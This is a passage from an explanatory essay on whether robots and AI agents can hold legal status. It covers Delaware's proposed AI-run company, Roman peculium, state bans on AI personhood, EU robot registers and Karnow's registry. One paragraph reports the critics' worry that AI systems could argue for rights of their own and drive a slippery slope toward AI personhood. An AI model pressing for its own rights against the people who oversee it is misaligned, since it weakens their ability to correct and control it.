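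Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies, is now considering a cautious version of this idea. In July 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) presented the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), whose daily business an AI agent would manage. The company could own property, take on debts and appear in court in its own name. It would have one member, who must supply adequate capital but would not otherwise be liable for its debts, except in cases such as fraud. AICs could operate only in a supervised 30-month trial, and officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it.

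In a 2023 essay in *Science*, John Nay and his co-authors argued that several states have no clear ban on companies run entirely by AI. The lack of a clear ban is weaker than permission, and the AIC does not rely on it. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Delaware AIC* that the scheme's two advocates have a stake in it. Nay's firm, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would help run the trial.

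Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the member may be "a person or an entity". Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft bill of 2 June, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), however, only an entity organised in Delaware can apply, and the definition of "entity" excludes individuals. There may therefore be one more company between the human and the AI agent. Applicants must also swear that they can terminate the agent if officials end the trial early.

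The AIC only weakly supports the view that a legal entity can do without humans. Its designers let software manage the company, but they kept a member to provide the money and officials who can shut the company down. Still, it shows that a human can stand behind an AI-run entity without directing it, which Nevejans's dilemma leaves out.

Hoel and Aguirre object to any such company. Over several centuries, companies have gained many of the rights of persons, including, in the United States, the right to spend money on elections. Hoel argues that an AI system running a company "inherits all those rights too". Strictly speaking, the rights would still belong to the company, just as a company's money does not belong to its human director. In practice, the difference would be small if no human could overrule the system.

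They also predict a slippery slope, because people sympathise with AI more readily than with companies and AI systems can argue for rights of their own. Nevejans expressed the same fear in 2018. The growth of American companies' rights makes the prediction plausible, but that growth took far longer than the 30 months of Delaware's trial. A legislature that watches the trial closely could stop extending rights.

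According to Quinn, Delaware's legislators had not yet introduced the bill by 19 November 2026. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October to request documents about the plan.

### Trusts, slaves and accountable agents

Under the trust model, a human trustee would manage money set aside for the robot. The signatories were right that this would not settle liability, because trust law determines who manages the money, not who must pay for an accident. A producer could put money into a trust for accident victims, but that would be a compensation fund, and the robot would need no legal status. The signatories' objection that a trust still needs a human is weaker, because they had just rejected the legal entity model on the ground that a robot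 has no human behind it.

Pagallo's main criticism was that the list of three models is incomplete. He distinguished three positions that a robot could occupy in civil law:

- **Legal person.** It has rights and duties of its own, as a company does.
- **Accountable agent.** Its acts create rights and obligations, often for someone else, although it need not be a legal person.
- **Source of responsibility.** It is a thing whose behaviour makes a human liable, as a dog's bite makes its owner liable.

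Roman law classed slaves as things, yet they were accountable agents who ran shops and traded on a large scale. A master could give a slave money or other property, called the *peculium*, to do business with. If the slave bought grain on credit and did not pay, the seller could sue the master, but ordinarily only up to the value of the peculium. This kept masters from being ruined by their slaves' decisions and gave trading partners something to claim against. Pagallo suggested a digital peculium for shared self-driving cars, comparable to the public funds that compensate victims of road accidents, though he did not recommend Roman law as such.

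If a factory owner gives a purchasing robot a peculium of 20,000 euros and it orders parts for 30,000, the supplier can recover only 20,000 euros from the owner. The robot owns nothing and cannot be sued. The supplier loses 10,000 euros but could have asked about the limit before accepting the order. A pedestrian whom the robot knocks down has no such opportunity, so the peculium suits contracts better than accidents.

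The peculium refutes the letter only if the signatories meant to list every way the law can deal with a robot's acts, in which case they left out an important one. It is no counterexample if they meant to list the ways of being a legal person, because the slave was not one. Pagallo read them as opposing any legal agency for robots on principle, but none of their three objections rules out a robot placing orders with its owner's money. He himself advised against full legal personality for robots in the medium term and wanted governments to test forms of accountability in limited trials, as Japan had done in special zones for robotics. He also thought the Parliament partly to blame for the confusion, since "the status of electronic persons" could refer to personhood, to accountability in business, or to both.

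More seriously, the list leaves out the possibility of a new status. The Parliament had asked about "a specific legal status", and legislators do not have to copy an existing model. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez point out that the company was itself once new and controversial. The signatories showed that three existing models fit robots badly, but to rule out every other status they would have needed a reason that applies to any status. Their claim that humans can already be made to pay comes closest, because it removes the main purpose of creating a new status.

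### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states have closed the question by statute. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four that prohibit AI personhood. Three such laws are:

- **Idaho (2022):** nobody may grant personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects or elements of the environment.
- **North Dakota (2023):** the legal definition of "person" excludes AI, along with animals, objects and the environment.
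- **Utah (2024):** government bodies may neither grant legal personhood to AI nor recognise it. The ban also covers land, bodies of water, plants and animals.

Kentucky has only a proposal, from September 2026, which came after the legislature's regular session for the year had ended.

The enacted laws group AI with rivers and animals because legislators were also reacting to campaigns for the rights of nature. Idaho's law would rule out legal personhood like the Whanganui River's, as well as electronic personhood. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, similarly observes that arguments for it follow the pattern of earlier ones for corporations, animals and trees.

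These laws would probably not stop an AIC, because the legal person would be the company, not the software that manages it. American states generally recognise companies formed in other states, so a Delaware AIC might be able to do business in Idaho. Ohio legislators anticipated this possibility in House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, which would deny AI legal personhood and bar it from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

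## Whether entry in a register could give a robot legal status

Companies become legal persons when an official enters them in a register, which raises the question of whether a robot could acquire legal status the same way. Under German law, for example, a GmbH does not exist as such until a court enters it in the commercial register. Such a register is called constitutive because the entry itself creates the status.

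Most registers do less. A vehicle register identifies a car and the person who answers for it, and the car remains a thing. Other entries record what money is available to pay for damage. The delivery robot that injured a cyclist, causing losses of 1 million euros, shows the difference:

| What the entry does | Familiar example | Entry for the delivery robot | What the cyclist gains |
|---|---|---|---|
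| Identifies the machine and who answers for it | Car registration | Serial number, producer and operator | The name of someone to sue |
| Records the money behind it | Proof of motor insurance | Insurer or fund, and any limit on payment | Knowledge of where to claim and how much is available |
| Creates a legal person | Company registration | The robot, with assets of its own | A new defendant, perhaps with too little money |

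The robot itself owes the cyclist compensation only in the last case. One register can combine these functions. Company registers, for example, both create companies and publish the names of their directors.

### The Parliament's two proposals for a register

In paragraph 2 of the resolution, Members of the European Parliament called for a "comprehensive Union system of registration of advanced robots", limited to categories for which it was relevant and necessary. They left it to the Commission to work out the criteria and to investigate whether a new EU agency should run the register. Members wanted the register for identification. In the annex, they said its purpose was "traceability" and to make their other recommendations easier to implement. In the annex's proposals on liability, they asked for compulsory insurance and a compensation fund and did not mention electronic persons.

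Under paragraph 59(e), each robot would have its own number in an EU register, and anyone dealing with the robot could look up the nature of its fund, the names of the contributors and the limits of the fund's liability for damage to property. The restriction to property is important because in paragraph 52 Members opposed limiting compensation for other kinds of damage merely because a robot had caused it. The cyclist might learn from the register that the fund would pay only part of the price of the bicycle, but that limit would not apply to compensation for the injury.

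Members of the European Parliament did not make registration a condition of the electronic personality in paragraph 59(f) of the resolution, nor did they suggest that registering a robot would make it an electronic person. The draft resolution, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), also kept the two separate. A register of robots works without electronic persons, but electronic persons would need some public record so that anyone they owed money could find them and learn what they owned.

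### Earlier ideas for artificial agents

The idea of registering artificial agents is two decades older than the resolution. In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996), the American lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed a "Turing Registry" for programs that act on their own across computer networks. He expected so many of these programs to interact that no court could single out the mistake behind an accident. His example was Alef, an imaginary air traffic control system made up of programs written by aircraft manufacturers, pilots, controllers and Alef itself. Alef might wrongly attribute an aircraft's sudden loss of altitude to a fuel problem when the aircraft had just missed another plane, and nobody could have foreseen that particular error.

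The registry would work as follows:

1. A developer submits a program, and the registry assesses how it behaves and what it could damage.
2. The registry quotes a premium, which rises with the program's intelligence and with the difficulty of controlling it.
3. When the developer pays, the registry inserts an encrypted certificate into the program.
4. Airlines, hotels and other businesses let only certified programs into their systems, so developers have a reason to register even if no law requires it.
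5. If a certified program contributes to an accident, the registry pays without asking who was at fault.

Karnow's scheme combines a safety certificate with a kind of insurance. The registry pays the victim, and the program does not become a legal person. In a 1994 article, Karnow outlined a way to treat "electronic personalities" as full legal entities, but he acknowledged in 1996 that this did not solve the problem of tangled causes. He also conceded that the registry might not cover people outside the computer network, such as residents who lose power because Alef has diverted it, and the cyclist is in much the same position.

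Allen and Widdison (1996), in *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, did consider making computers legal persons. They were interested in deals that a trading computer concludes by itself, when its owner knows nothing of the particular deal and can hardly have intended it. They examined three possible reasons for giving the computer legal personality:

- **Moral entitlement.** A self-conscious computer might deserve protection. They set this reason aside, because the law of contract had to protect the people who traded through the computer.
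- **Social reality.** If people regard the computer, and not its owner, as the source of an offer, the law may come under pressure to do the same. Allen and Widdison would look for a trading strategy as sophisticated as a human trader's.
- **Convenience.** Personality might be simpler than the alternatives, such as relaxing the requirement of intention or treating the computer as its owner's agent.

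None of these reasons depends on a register. A legislature that found one of them convincing could use a register to show which computers qualified, but the entry would only carry out a decision it had made on other grounds. Allen and Widdison also count ships among existing legal persons. In admiralty law, a claimant can sue the ship itself and have it sold to pay a debt, whether or not the ship is registered.

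Pagallo listed registries among the options that the letter's signatories had overlooked. He argued that lawmakers could register robots, provide them with capital or publish their financial position, all without making them legal persons. He pointed out that the EU had operated for almost two decades before it had legal personality. His argument holds for registers that identify robots or record the money behind them. But he also cited Karnow for the idea of registering robots "just like corporations". This comparison is misleading because registration makes a corporation a legal person, and Karnow's registry would not have done that for programs.

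### Applying the letter's arguments

Euronews (2018), Gizmodo and Pagallo quote no passage from the letter that mentions registration. Whether the signatories' arguments count against a register depends on what an entry in it does.

Suppose that the delivery robot's entry gives only its serial number, producer and operator. The entry gives the robot no rights, just as a number plate gives a car none, so it does not conflict with the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The robot needs no representative, because the operator is responsible for it. The entry also makes liability harder to escape, since the cyclist now has the name and address of someone to claim against. Such a register supports the signatories' claim that a human can be held liable.

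Registration would help less against someone who runs an AI agent anonymously on a rented server, since a person who wants to stay hidden has no reason to register. Server companies could refuse to host unregistered agents, much as Karnow expected airlines and hotels to turn such agents away, but some would probably host them anyway.

Adding the robot's insurance policy or compensation fund to the entry changes little. Humans still pay the premiums and manage the fund, and ordinary law still determines who is liable. If legislators capped what contributors to the fund owed, as paragraph 59(c) would allow, the cyclist might recover only part of the loss. The cap would cause that shortfall, and the register would at least make the cap public.

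Nevejans seems to have had no objection to this second kind of register. In her 2016 study, she wrote that insurance, "perhaps combined with a compensation fund", would compensate victims far more effectively than electronic persons. She cited paragraphs 31(a) to (e) of the draft, and 31(e) contained the registration number and the EU register. But she did not discuss the register, and she did not approve of everything she cited, since she objected to the payments to robots in 31(b). Her study is also not evidence of what the other signatories thought.

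Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, likewise supported regulation but opposed personhood in *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (Robohub, 2017). He welcomed the proposed European agency and wanted safety certification for robots, citing aviation, where certification and accident investigation have made flying safe. He called personhood "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist".

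The signatories' objections apply fully only if the entry makes the robot a legal person. Even then, registration would not provide the human representative whose absence they objected to. If nobody has agreed to act for the robot, the cyclist's lawyer has nobody to negotiate with. The owner would have as much incentive as before to shed liability, and registration would provide a way to do it, because ten entries could divide one fleet into ten poorly funded debtors, as in Zucca's analysis.

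### Capital, insurance and a named human

Supporters of a constitutive register can reasonably reply that a registrar can refuse an entry. Legislators could require a robot to have enough capital, a valid insurance policy and a named human representative before it is registered. Company law already imposes similar conditions. A German GmbH needs share capital of at least 25,000 euros, and its founders must have contributed at least half of that minimum before they apply to register it.

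Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, proposes similar conditions for letting future AI systems with self-awareness and agency manage private, noncorporate firms as legal persons. The conditions are federal registration and reporting, capital requirements in return for limited liability, and rules for removing an AI manager.

If the register required a named human for each robot, the robot would have someone to represent it, which would answer the letter's objection to the legal entity model. Needing a representative does not prevent anyone from being a legal person. Chopra and White observe that mentally incapacitated people may also need agents to exercise their legal capacities.

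These conditions would help the cyclist, but they do not seem to require making the robot a legal person. A German car owner cannot register a car without proof of insurance, and the insurer must notify the registration office when the cover ends. Legislators could similarly require an operator to name a contact and have 1 million euros of cover before putting a delivery robot on the street. The cyclist would recover the whole loss from the insurer. If the loss were instead 1.5 million euros, the cyclist could sue the operator for the remaining 500,000, provided the law made the operator liable. Making the robot an electronic person with the same insurance would leave the cyclist no better off, and worse off if the robot's liability replaced the operator's.

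Capital is weaker protection than insurance. A company may spend its capital on ordinary business after registration, so a creditor cannot count on it. Even a robot company's full 25,000 euros would cover only 2.5% of the cyclist's loss.

Personhood has the advantage of separating the robot's assets from its operator's. If the operator went bankrupt, its other creditors could not take the robot's money. But they also could not take money held by an insurer or an independent compensation fund.

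The best remaining argument for letting registration confer legal status is Wagner's example of a home-built robot, because it would give victims a single insured defendant. But EU law already lets victims of traffic accidents claim directly from the car's insurer, and legislators could extend that right to people injured by home-built robots without giving the robots legal status.

### Which machines would qualify

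Any register of "advanced" robots needs a test for what counts as advanced. Nevejans found no real consensus among scientists even on what a robot is. She noted that surgeons operate most surgical robots remotely and pilots control most drones, so neither is easily classed as autonomous, though both raise serious safety questions. She also quoted a technical standard that gives mobile robots with collision avoidance as examples of smart robots, a definition that might include a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids furniture.

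The disagreements among experts that she feared over a robot's autonomy would matter more for a constitutive register, where the entry determines whether the robot is a legal person, than for one that only identifies machines. An operator that wrongly leaves the delivery robot off an identification register may have to pay a fine, but the cyclist's claim is unaffected. With a constitutive register, a mistake about the robot's autonomy could mean that the cyclist has sued the wrong defendant.

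Legislators can avoid the dispute by choosing a registration test that does not depend on autonomy. Under EU drone rules, operators generally have to register if they fly a drone that weighs 250 grams or more, or one with a camera or other sensor that can capture personal data. Anyone can check the weight with a kitchen scale. A similar rule for delivery robots could be based on their weight, speed and use of public pavements.

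A test broad enough to put every robot vacuum cleaner on the register could create bureaucracy and hold back robotics. Fortune reported in 2016 that Patrick Schwarzkopf of the VDMA, a German engineering association, made the same complaint about the plan for electronic persons, which he expected to be "very bureaucratic".

### What counts as one robot

Software makes it difficult to say what a register should list, as Karnow foresaw in 1996. Programs can copy themselves, change their own code and run in pieces on several computers, and a perfect copy is indistinguishable from the original. He therefore proposed certifying the messages that programs exchange. Each message would carry an encrypted tag, and a computer would reject any message without one. It would not matter which copy had sent the message, or whether the program had changed since its certification.

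The delivery robot is easier to identify because it has a body. Its chassis can carry a number even if the software that steers it runs on a distant server, controls 500 other robots and changes every week. The cyclist needs only that number to trace the operator. The EU's drone rules are simpler still, since an operator ordinarily registers once and puts the same number on every drone.

If the robot is a legal person, the register's rules have to define what that person consists of. Suppose the operator moves the software to a new chassis after the accident and scraps the old one. If the person was the chassis, the cyclist's debtor has been destroyed. If it was the software, the debt moves with it, but copying the software to ten chassis might then produce ten debtors, or one debtor with ten chassis. It is also unclear whether an update that rewrites most of the software would cancel the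 debt.

Company law avoids such puzzles by attaching the debt to the company, whatever happens to its staff and property. A bakery company still owes its debts after it has replaced every oven and employee. Legislators could likewise define the electronic person as an entry in the register, say number 4417, whatever chassis and software its operator assigns to it. This would work, but the legal person would then be very like a company, with the robot as its equipment.

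### Registers for AI systems in 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems. Before marketing most high-risk systems in listed fields such as hiring, education and credit, a provider must enter its name and contact details and the system's name and purpose. Entries on policing and migration go into a section that the public cannot see. Registration gives a system no legal status. The database lists systems rather than individual machines, so the cyclist could not use it to identify the robot involved. A delivery robot would also probably fall outside the listed fields.

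Under the Act, a provider can decide that a system in one of the listed fields is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. The provider must still enter the system in the database, which lets officials check the decision. In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping this duty and postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Dropping the duty would make wrong classifications harder to notice, but neither change would affect the legal status of any AI system.

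*The Rights Monster*, which Hoel and Aguirre wrote to oppose legal personhood for AI, also recommends registration. This is further evidence that one can want a register and reject electronic personhood.

In 2025, developers working with the Ethereum blockchain proposed ERC-8004, a standard meant to help AI agents from different organisations find and assess one another. *Registering the Machine* describes one registry that gives each agent a portable identifier, another that collects feedback on its past dealings and a third that concerns validation. An entry does not change an agent's legal status. It may not even identify anyone who is responsible for the agent, because a blockchain address need not reveal its owner's name. The identifier is also designed to be "censorship-resistant", which would be a serious defect in a constitutive register, because officials must be able to remove an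 agent whose insurance has lapsed.

Delaware's proposal for an artificial intelligence company comes closest to a constitutive register with conditions of entry, but the company would have the legal status, not the AI agent. A cyclist injured by the company's delivery robot would sue the company.
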